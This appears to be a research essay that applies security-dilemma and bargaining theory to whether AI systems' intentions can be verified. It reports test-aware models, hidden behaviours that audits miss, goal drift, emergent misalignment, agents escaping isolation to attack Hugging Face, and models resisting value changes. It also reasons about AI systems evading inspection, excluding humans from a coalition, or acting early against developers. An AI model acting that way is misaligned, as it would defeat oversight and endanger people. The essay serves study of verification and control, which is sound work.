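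An inspector can treat an AI system's written reasoning like the minutes of a cabinet meeting, which are revealing as long as nobody writes them with foreign readers in mind. Once a state expects its rival to read them, they become declarations, which Rosato says great powers rightly discount. Sonnet failed to suppress a thought, while Astra could control its written reasoning, which suggests that internal activity may remain informative for longer than written reasoning. But these were different models on different tasks, and nobody has yet shown that models could not learn to control their internal activity too.

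### Systems that recognise a test

The blackmail experiment showed that a model's good conduct can depend partly on its recognising a test. Developers now try to measure how often models do this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release and found that it mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent of samples.

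In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still took little reassurance from low rates of misbehaviour. It had only three days for its tests, and Astra recognised that it was being tested in many of them.

An AI system's awareness that it may be in a test also makes its bad conduct hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often remarked that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet say whether Astra attacked because it believed the targets were fake. If so, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones.

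These rates cover only what models write. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that developers underestimate test awareness because models can have it without stating it. Different measures can disagree. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did, while results from Petri suggested the opposite. He adds that Anthropic seemed sure the Petri result was wrong.

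A better test would be hard for the model to tell from ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to AI models and had Astra and Sol redo the final step, with another model simulating the computer's responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. OpenAI also showed a judge model the original and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulation 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

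OpenAI could do this because it had a large archive of ordinary work. Nobody has a comparable archive of invasions in which to replay a rival's military system. Besides, a hostile system that attacks only when it is sure the occasion is real will pass every test that leaves it in doubt, so it does not have to recognise every test.

Internal evidence can sometimes help where conduct is ambiguous. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that interpretability analysis indicated the model knew at the time that they were transgressive. Such evidence distinguishes a knowing violation from a blunder, which matters to anyone who shares Waltz's worry that states may stumble into war.

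But models still surprise developers who have full access to them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited increased uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A foreign inspector would probably know less about a system than the company that trained it.

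### An audit in the security game

In the security game, an actor should show restraint only if the probability that the other side is an aggressor is below 1/3 with the mild payoffs, or below 1/23 with the severe ones. Suppose the actor puts the chance that the rival's system is hostile at 0.4 before any inspection. It should then arm under either set of payoffs, unless an audit lowers that estimate below the relevant threshold.

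Imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 400 are hostile and 600 benign. The audit clears 90 per cent of the benign ones, or 540, and wrongly raises an alarm about the other 60. Let *m* be the share of hostile systems that it also clears. After a clean audit, the probability that the system is hostile is

400*m* / (400*m* + 540).

The share of cleared systems that are hostile is below 1/3 if the audit clears fewer than 270 hostile systems, or 67.5 per cent of them. It is below 1/23 if the audit clears fewer than about 24.5, or roughly 6 per cent. An audit can therefore justify restraint under the mild payoffs even if it misses most hostile systems, but under the severe payoffs it must catch about 94 per cent of them.

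The table shows what would follow if real audits of hostile systems missed as many as the investigator missed in *AuditBench*.

| Detection rate taken from *AuditBench* | Hostile systems cleared | Chance of hostility after a clean audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best tool, models trained on documents with mild secrecy training | 13.4% | 9% |
| Best tool, all models | 42.0% | 24% |
| Chat alone, all models | 64.5% | 32% |
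| Average tool, hardest models | 77.8% | 37% |

With the mild payoffs, every row except the last would justify restraint, though chat alone would only barely do so. With the severe payoffs, no row would justify it, not even the best tool on the models that suited it best.

If four audits with the best overall tool were independent, only about 3 per cent of hostile systems would pass them all. The chance that a system with four clean results was hostile would also be about 3 per cent, which is low enough for restraint even with the severe payoffs. But about a third of benign systems would fail at least one audit, and their owners might start arming in response to the accusation.

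The audits would not be independent in any case. Chat alone found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but the bias against AI regulation in only one of 16. If a method tends to miss a behaviour, repeating it will mostly produce the same mistake. An inspector would gain more by combining methods that fail on different systems, as Petri and plain chat partly do. Petri was much better than chat at revealing models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, but worse at finding the concern for animals.

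### From test models to real ones

*AuditBench* doesn't measure how often an audit would clear a benign system. All 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knows this and must always name ten suspected behaviours. A real inspector would have to decide whether there was anything to find. The calculation's 90 per cent figure is therefore an assumption, and it matters as much as the detection rate. If the audit cleared only half of benign systems, the highest acceptable rate of clearing hostile ones would be 37.5 per cent with the mild payoffs and 3.4 per cent with the severe ones.

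The detection rates may also not hold outside the laboratory. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they implanted each behaviour through brief specialised training, which tends to leave clear traces in a network. An aim that developed gradually during a model's main training might be spread more widely and be harder to find. Their main results also come from a single base model.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that helped with the easy models often lowered the success rate on the hard ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group future systems will resemble, and advise testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

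The auditor and its targets may also have been too similar. A Claude model wrote the sample conversations that taught half of the targets their behaviours, and another Claude model was the auditor. The critique of the Opus 4.8 system card raises a similar concern about Anthropic's evaluations, in which models from one family judge one another and may agree because they share assumptions. A rival's system would have less in common with the auditor, because different developers would have built it with different data, perhaps working mainly in another language.

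Even a perfectly accurate average would not settle whether a rival's intentions can be read, because an aggressor, like a hostile programmer, would choose whatever the inspector handles worst. For a rival skilled enough to do that, the last row of the table is a better guide than the first. Even that row may be too optimistic, since the researchers trained their hardest models to withhold confessions rather than to defeat every tool an inspector might use.

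## Does reading a system now reveal what it will want later?

An audit that proved a rival's system harmless today would still not reveal future intentions, which Rosato considers the harder problem and Mearsheimer calls "simply unknowable". Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even leaders who sincerely support the status quo "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path", because minds change, new leaders come to power, values shift, and new opportunities and dangers arise.

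States worry about what other states will want later partly because armies take a long time to build. A state that would need five years to rearm has to know what its neighbour will want in five years.

Each item on Jervis's list has a counterpart in AI systems. New opportunities and dangers reach a system as new inputs, even if its weights stay the same. Its mind can change, in a sense, as it accumulates memory and text. Its values can shift if developers train it further or it modifies itself. A new leader can arrive when the owner installs a successor or somebody else takes control. Someone inspecting today's weights could foresee some of these four changes much better than others.

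### The same weights in a new situation

A system's weights don't change on their own. If its instructions, memory and settings also stay the same, it will respond to a given input next year much as it does today, but the inspector doesn't know which inputs it will receive.

Suppose a state that depends on a river puts its army under the control of a short program, which runs once a year.

1. Read the river's flow as a percentage of today's flow.
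2. If it is 70 or lower, send the army to seize the dam upstream.
3. Otherwise, keep the army in its barracks.

Nothing in this program is random or hidden, and an inspector could prove in a minute what it does at any level of flow. But whether it will invade still depends on the rain. Suppose the flow is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 points each year. An invasion is then impossible in the first two years. Three dry years in a row would cause one, so the chance of invasion by the third year is 1/8. The chance is 7/32, or about 22 per cent, within five years and about 34 per cent within ten.

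The security game's thresholds were 1/3 with the mild payoffs and 1/23 with the severe ones. With the mild payoffs, an actor that had to choose once for the next five years should therefore restrain itself. If it had to choose for ten years, it should arm, though the decision would be close. With the severe payoffs, it could safely commit to restraint for only two years, even though it knows everything about the program.

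The rival state has still learned a great deal from reading the program. It knows that the program responds only to the river and at what flow the army will move, so it can watch the gauge and start rearming when the flow drops to 90. It might also let more water through the dam. Governments announce red lines too, but a rival can't check whether they mean them.

A neural network has no such list of triggers for an inspector to read, and small differences in input can matter a lot. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed models in a stock-trading simulation to maximise profit, then sent a user message telling them to minimise carbon emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original instruction in every run. The Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually abandoned it. An inspector who held the weights and the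 original instructions would therefore also need to know who will be able to send messages to the system.

### Memory and accumulated text

An agent that works for days keeps adding to the text it responds to. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether this causes goal drift, their term for an agent departing from its original goal. They put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment portfolio, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed the agent towards the opposite goal, but none contained an order to change.

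The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than without pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. Telling the agents to ignore every other objective reduced drift significantly in all cases.

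In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back. This matters for security because a system told to build up power for a limited purpose might keep seeking it afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though after the longest profit phases it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit.

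Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, most models drifted much less, so length alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier answers with random strings, it drifted more as the strings accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

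On the same test, Menon and colleagues found practically no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini, an older model they included for comparison. But when the newer models took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already mismanaged for 30 quarters, several continued in the same direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An inspector who had watched these models manage only their own portfolios would have judged nearly all of them steady. A smaller experiment with a simulated hospital queue showed that the effect also varies with the setting.

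Argument and reading can also change a model. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9 per cent. They also set tasks in which the model's choice of action implied a position. Both models shifted about 40 per cent of the time on these tasks, so asking Claude for its opinion would have understated the change in its conduct. Grok 4's stated political positions shifted in 27.2 per cent of cases after it read long texts on the subject, without any debate.

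Changing one's mind after hearing an argument is not a fault. Geng and colleagues also chose debate questions on which models often disagree, where shifts are probably easiest to produce. But if others can talk a system out of a war, they might also be able to talk it into one.

Many agents now also keep notes from one task to the next. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions undoes what it has learned under different ones. The instructions first described the agent as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one that favoured quick, decisive action, let the agent accumulate memories under it, and then restored the first description but kept the memories. An AI judge scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five difficult tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 at the start,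 7.0 under the second description with its memories, and 5.4 after the first description was restored, so about 68 per cent of the change remained.

This was a small pilot with one family of models. The weights never changed, so deleting the memories as well would have returned the agent to its starting point. No government can undo its experiences this way. But an inspector who read only the restored description would have expected a cautious agent.

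Memory can also change without anyone intending it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents that repeatedly summarise their own notes lose information. For example, "a foreign patrol crossed the border by mistake in fog" might become "a foreign patrol crossed the border". *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that conduct can drift in this way without retraining, and describes the feedback through shared memory as a form of implicit self-modification.

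An inspector can read most of an agent's notes because they are ordinary text, but reading them does not show how the agent will use them. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that agents that had the correct fact available failed to act on it about half the time. Inspectors would learn more by running copies of the system with many invented histories, including hostile ones, and seeing which of them change its conduct. The histories would have to be long enough to reveal late changes. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable as it gained experience and then suddenly collapsed at round 60, so a test of 50 rounds would have missed the collapse.

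### Further training

Further training changes a system's weights, so an earlier inspection no longer describes them. Even training on a narrow subject can change conduct elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure computer code, also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. They discovered this by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

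Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama 3.3 for their audits. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training the same model on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The training examples in such experiments can be subtle. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of 6,000 that give slightly bad advice, such as investing an emergency fund in volatile assets.

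The same thing could happen to a military system. A defence ministry might train its system to deceive enemy radar and find that the system had also become less honest in negotiations. Nobody would have intended this change, so a spy who had read all the ministry's plans would not know about it.

Researchers disagree about how predictable these effects are. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two explanations. One is that narrow training activates features of a "misaligned persona" that the network already contains. The other is that general misconduct is a more stable solution for the training process than misconduct confined to one subject, and fits the training examples with less error. On either account, inspecting today's weights might reveal some of the danger in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues offer some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They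 recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow training, and used it to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. When the researchers removed a superficial difference in the data, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The internal activity the researchers measured moved back and forth both when a model was getting better and when it was getting worse, so it would have given an inspector little warning.

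Comparing a single overall score before and after training can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. The type of change matters to a rival, who would care much more about a new readiness to strike first than about a general decline in politeness.

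If the owner shares the training data beforehand, an inspector can train a copy in the same way and test the result. Without the data, the inspector can estimate how the system would respond to various kinds of training, but cannot tell from the weights which kind its owner will choose. A system that updates its own weights as it works is even harder to predict, because its training data will come from events that have not happened yet.

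### Successors and new owners

An owner can also delete the weights an inspector has read and install different ones. In 2026 Anthropic published safety documents for new models in June, July and September. A successor from the same developer will probably resemble its predecessor in some ways, so today's system is some evidence about the next one, though the evidence gets weaker with each generation. If the system chose its own successor, the obstacle from Löb's theorem would also prevent it from proving that a successor that reasons the same way is safe.

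Someone new can take control of a system without changing its weights. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the instructions to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

Most owners would consider the second response a defect, but a rival that trusted the original instructions might prefer it. A perfectly obedient system does what its instructions say, and an election, a coup or a theft could change who writes them. An inspector who established that a system was perfectly obedient would therefore learn almost nothing about its future conduct, and would still have to predict what a government will want, which is the problem Rosato started with.

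### Keeping a system the same

The simplest remedy is to freeze the system. Rosato's conditions for trusting past conduct include having the same leaders and the same goals, and a frozen system would meet these two better than any government could. Attestation might show that nobody has altered it. A year of peaceful conduct would then be evidence about the same system that will run next year.

The freeze would have to cover memory and instructions as well as weights. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with faulty memories, describes an agent that hears from a satisfied user that caffeine relieves headaches and stores this as fact. With its memory frozen, the agent would keep relying on what it learned in training. But circumstances would still change, even for the program that watches the river, which is as frozen as a system can be.

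Even if a system can change, repeated inspection limits how long a change can go unnoticed. Suppose that a peaceful system has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile each month, and that inspectors always notice when it has. Just before an inspection *m* months after the last one, the chance that the system is hostile is 1 − 0.99^*m*. This stays below 1/3 if inspectors come at least every 40 months, and below 1/23 if they come at least every 4 months. Real inspectors miss things, which makes the risk higher, and real changes need not arrive at a steady rate. Tallam argues that the inspection schedule should follow the deepest part of the system that is still changing, even if another part is easier to read.

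No schedule of inspections could stop an owner from deliberately replacing the system between visits. The owner could load different weights within minutes of the inspectors leaving, while a rival that had disarmed might need years to rearm. Tanks and missiles are easier to inspect in this respect because factories take time to build new ones.

An agreement to give notice before modification would help with this. Each side would announce every change and let the other test the new version before it went into use. Inspectors could then run old tests on both versions and concentrate on the differences. The owner might also discover side effects of training that it had missed. Attestation would have to reveal any version that the owner had not announced. Notice would work fairly well against accidental changes, but an aggressor could still break the agreement on the day it chose to attack.

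Developers could also try to build systems that preserve their own goals. Arike and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to. A rival's correct reading of such a system would stay valid for longer, but if the rival misread it, as the investigator in *AuditBench* often did, the hidden aim would last just as long. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction by their owners. The title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* expresses a similar concern about training a model to behave the same way in different circumstances. Even if a system holds firmly to its goals, its owner may still be able to switch it off and install another.

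All these remedies require an owner to give something up, and a freeze requires the most. An owner that finds a dangerous fault in its system needs to repair it. Systems can also benefit from experience. *RPMem* (2026) describes a way for agents to build up a learned memory across sessions. On one test of how well agents keep track of their users, it raised the accuracy of five language models by 6 to 20 percentage points over the better of two simpler approaches. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes agents whose drives, as well as their knowledge, adapt from one task to the next. It suggests that such agents would be valuable in defensive cybersecurity, where equipment fails and opponents intervene. An army would want its systems to adapt for the same reasons, but its rival would then find them harder to predict. Freezing a system also gives an opponent unlimited time to look for its weaknesses.

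States might therefore accept only a partial freeze. For example, a state could freeze the system that decides whether to fire but keep improving the ones that analyse satellite images and estimate the enemy's plans. Its rival could then learn how the frozen system responds to any report, but not what reports the other systems will send it next year.

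## Would security competition end if intentions were known?

If inspection worked, each side could read the other's system correctly, confirm that it is the one running, and learn at once of any change. That would remove the uncertainty about intentions that Mearsheimer's theory, unlike Waltz's, needs to explain competition between peaceful states. But states also arm and fight for reasons that have little to do with this uncertainty, and some of those reasons would apply to AI systems too.

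### Why rational actors fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that war between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things both sides could have kept by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. An explanation has to show why the two sides could not reach a deal that both preferred to war, and pointing to anarchy or mutual fear does not show this.

His example is a dispute between two people over $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. In general, let the prize be worth 1, let *w* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *w* − *a* and *w* + *b*. This bargaining range is as wide as the combined cost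 of the war, so it exists whenever fighting is costly, provided that neither side enjoys gambling.

States can fail to reach a deal within the range because each knows things the other doesn't. If both people in the example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. They could compare what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. Fearon sees this problem in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they underestimated Japan's army. Japan's leaders judged their army more accurately, but the Russians had no reason to believe their boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

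Inspection would help a good deal. A government whose system is readable cannot easily bluff about what that system would accept to avoid a war, and a rival that can run the system may also learn how well it fights. The weights don't contain the number of missiles, so someone would still have to count them. Fearon adds that fully rational actors with the same information should make the same estimate of who would win, but real analysts may disagree because war is complicated.

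Some prizes, such as a throne, also seem impossible to divide. Fearon accepted that this could cause war but doubted that it often did. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that the two sides could hold a lottery. If A would win a war for the throne with probability 0.6, a lottery can give A the same chance without the losses of fighting. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the two sides might draw the result from a war simulator that they both trust. But whoever loses the lottery can refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

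This is a commitment problem, in which an agreement would benefit all sides, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. Fearon and Powell regard such problems as the other main reason rational states fight. Better information does not remove them, because both sides may already know the agreement will not hold.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Removing private information would therefore remove one way wars start, but it is hard to say how many wars that would prevent.

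### Known enemies

Some intentions are hostile, and an actor that reads them will arm. Suppose that one actor in five is an aggressor and that the severe payoffs of the security game apply. Without inspection, every peaceful actor arms, because a 20 per cent chance of aggression is far above the 1/23 threshold for arming. With perfect inspection on both sides, two peaceful actors can both disarm, and such pairs make up 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the total. In the other 36 per cent, at least one side is an aggressor and arming continues.

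Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 as its uncertainty about Germany was shrinking. For much of the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure that nothing they were willing to give would be enough. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Germany may have remained unsure whether Britain would fight, but Powell thinks this does little to explain the German air offensive in the summer of 1940.

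Long civil wars are also evidence against the idea that wars end once the two sides understand each other. Powell cites later work by Fearon, who observed that after a few years the fighters usually have an accurate picture of each other's capabilities and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

Peace with a known enemy is expensive too. Powell describes a state that must keep buying weapons to deter an attack and might prefer a war that could remove the threat. If deterrence costs 3 a year and the rivalry will last 20 years, the state will spend 60, so a war with an expected cost of 50 looks cheaper. Certainty that the rival is hostile strengthens the case for war, because the state can no longer hope that there is no threat.

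### A promise that B cannot make

Commitment problems are more troubling because they can cause war between two actors that understand each other completely and would both prefer a peaceful deal.

Suppose that A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes the prize for that period and any later one, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. A would win a fight now with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, and by the second period A's chance will be 0.2.

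1. By fighting now, A gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 on average, and B gets 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.
2. In the second period, B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting. It will therefore concede no more than 0.3 to A.
3. In the first period, B can concede the whole prize but no more, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to A.
4. Since 1.5 is more than 1.3, A attacks.

| | A's total | B's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
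| **War now** | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| **A takes 0.8 and B takes 0.2 in both periods** | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| **The most that B will actually concede: 1 now and 0.3 later** | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Both sides would prefer the 80–20 division to war, and B would gladly promise it. But once B is strong it can get 0.7 by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.2. Both sides can foresee this from the start.

Powell's general condition is that such wars occur when the amount the rising side can get by fighting grows by more than peace would save. In the example, the value of war to B rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2, the two sides' costs of 0.1 each. The danger therefore comes from large, fast shifts in power. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, B would later concede up to 0.6, and peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to A. AI systems may be especially prone to fast shifts, since a developer can replace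 a system with a much more capable one in months.

Fearon finds the same logic in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Russia might have liked to promise not to use its future strength against Austria in the Balkans. Nobody could have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have gained by pushing harder, whatever its leaders had originally wanted. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. He does not think this alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made the German government more willing to risk war.

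In such a situation, uncertainty can sometimes keep the peace. Suppose B promises A the whole prize now and 0.6 later, and A is unsure whether B keeps its promises. A B that breaks its promise will offer only 0.1, which is just what A could then get by fighting. If *k* is the probability that B keeps its promise, peace is worth

1 + 0.6*k* + 0.1(1 − *k*) = 1.1 + 0.5*k*

to A, which is at least 1.5 if *k* is at least 0.8. An A that is 85 per cent sure of B therefore stays at peace. If A could read B's intentions, it would attack in the 15 per cent of cases where B was going to break its word. On the other hand, an A that is only 50 per cent sure of B attacks without inspection, and reading B would prevent that war half the time.

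B could also hand its decisions in the second period to a program that gives A 0.6, and let A read it. But B might replace the program once B is strong, and reading the program more carefully would not make that less likely. The calculation is the same as before, with *k* now the probability that the program stays in place, so A keeps the peace only if the chance of replacement is 20 per cent or less.

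A penalty might make B less likely to replace the program. Replacing it would raise B's share in the second period from 0.4 to 0.9, so B would have to forfeit something worth more than 0.5 for breaking the agreement. A third party or a jointly built machine could hold a deposit of that size. But if B can win a war four times out of five, it may also be able to seize the deposit.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can limit its new strength or transfer some of it to its rival, so the rival need not rely on promises about future conduct. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. The owner of a fast-improving AI system might similarly accept a cap on its computing power. Inspectors would then need to measure what the system can do, and knowing what it intends would matter less.

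### The dangers of being readable

Weaknesses an inspector finds in a rival's system could destabilize an otherwise stable peace. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.55. Each side can expect 0.45 from attacking first, so both prefer an even split. Now suppose each has inspected the other's systems and learned how to disable them, which raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.8. Each can then expect 0.7 from attacking first, and no division gives both sides that much. An even split is stable only while the attacker's chance of winning is at most 0.6. Binding programs could solve this problem as they solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but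 an actor that can override its program cannot commit itself to not attacking first. Fearon doubts that leaders have often faced a case this extreme, even in July 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

Being readable also affects threats. Clifton points out that carrying out a threat, like going to war, usually harms both sides, so a threat works only if the victim believes it. A system that others can read could prove that it will carry out its threats. If the victim is readable, the other side can see exactly which threats it gives in to. The victim might do better with a visible rule of never giving in, since a rival that threatens only for gain would then have no reason to threaten it. But if one side has bound itself to carry out its threat and the other has bound itself to refuse, the threat will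 be carried out, which both sides were trying to avoid.

Clifton illustrates the danger with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. If neither can commit in advance, there is an equilibrium in which each drives on a tenth of the time, so they crash once in a hundred games. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve and gets 1 for certain. Both therefore want to do it first, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash. Clifton calls this a commitment race, a term he takes from Daniel Kokotajlo. States that send delegates with incompatible demands run the same risk.

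Transparency could make such races better or worse. Clifton notes that a country that monitors its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while it is still under construction. But an irreversible commitment can sway a rival only if the rival can see it, so transparency also gives each side more reason to make one. The effect probably depends largely on timing. If each side can see the other's commitments taking shape, it can object or adjust its own, but if it first sees them when neither side can change anything, it learns of the coming conflict too late to prevent it.

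Human law deals with this partly by restricting what people may commit to. Clifton notes that the law typically does not let people who make a threat ask to be jailed if they fail to carry it out. AI systems that could bind themselves to anything would have no such restriction unless somebody imposed one.

### Who can read whom

Inspection may also be possible in only one direction. In Fearon's example of dividing $100, someone who knows that the other person will accept anything over $30 can offer $31 and keep $69. They don't fight, but the person whose limit is known gets almost none of the money saved by not fighting. An AI system that cared about its share would therefore have a reason to make itself harder to inspect, even if its aims were harmless.

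One-sided reading can also leave an arms race in place. Suppose a peaceful government can read a peaceful AI system perfectly, but the system thinks there is an even chance that the government is hostile. Even with the mild payoffs of the security game, that doubt is enough to make the system arm. The government sees that the system wants only safety, but also that it is going to arm. The government then gets 2 by arming and 0 by restraint, so it arms too. To avoid this, the government would have to become more readable or reassure the system in some other way.

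Yudkowsky thinks machines will have the advantage. On Twitter, Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, asked him for the strongest arguments against a stable balance of power among many AI systems. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligent systems could verify each other's commitments or jointly build a system they all trusted, so they would naturally form a coalition. The balance of power would hold among them and exclude humans, who cannot offer the same guarantees and would be less reliable partners. If none of the systems cared about people, the coalition would have no reason to protect people.

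D'Angelo compared this to the legal system, which mostly works even though prosecutors and defence lawyers speak the same jargon and deal with each other more often than with the people they represent. Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers together could not easily kill everyone else. That is a fair reply, and a coalition of superintelligent systems would also have no courts above it, as lawyers do. D'Angelo also thought that such systems would probably place some value on humans, and that stopping people from building rival systems would be much easier than exterminating humanity.

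Yudkowsky's argument depends on more than mutual readability. Systems that could make a deal excluding humans might not choose it, since programs that read each other can sustain many different bargains, including ones that give people a share. The coalition would also have commitment problems. If one member were expected to improve much faster than the rest, the others would have the same reason to attack it early as A has to attack B, unless all of them could bind their successors. Superintelligent systems might well manage this, but the argument then requires a further assumption about what they could build.

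Today, people hold the weights of AI systems and can test copies of them, though current audits would miss a good deal. An AI system ordinarily has no comparable access to another developer's system, and it cannot inspect a human government. If a system cared whether its developers would retrain or delete it next year, it would have only the second-hand evidence that Rosato considers so weak. The system would therefore still face the uncertainty about others' intentions that realists describe, even if people could read the system perfectly.

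Control of the weights also affects who can make a credible promise. People in A's position, strong now but expecting AI systems to outgrow them, would have a motive to stop those systems early. But while they hold the weights, they can limit the systems' growth and prevent them from replacing a rule, which Germany could not do to Russia in 1914. The AI system has no such control over people. A system that expected its developers to replace it would be the declining side, and their promise to treat it well would not bind their successors. This gives it a reason to act early only if it has substantial power to lose. If its chance of winning were 0.2 now and 0 later, fighting would be worth 0.3 in the two-period example, and its developers could easily offer more than that in the first period.

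### Coordination without reading code

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

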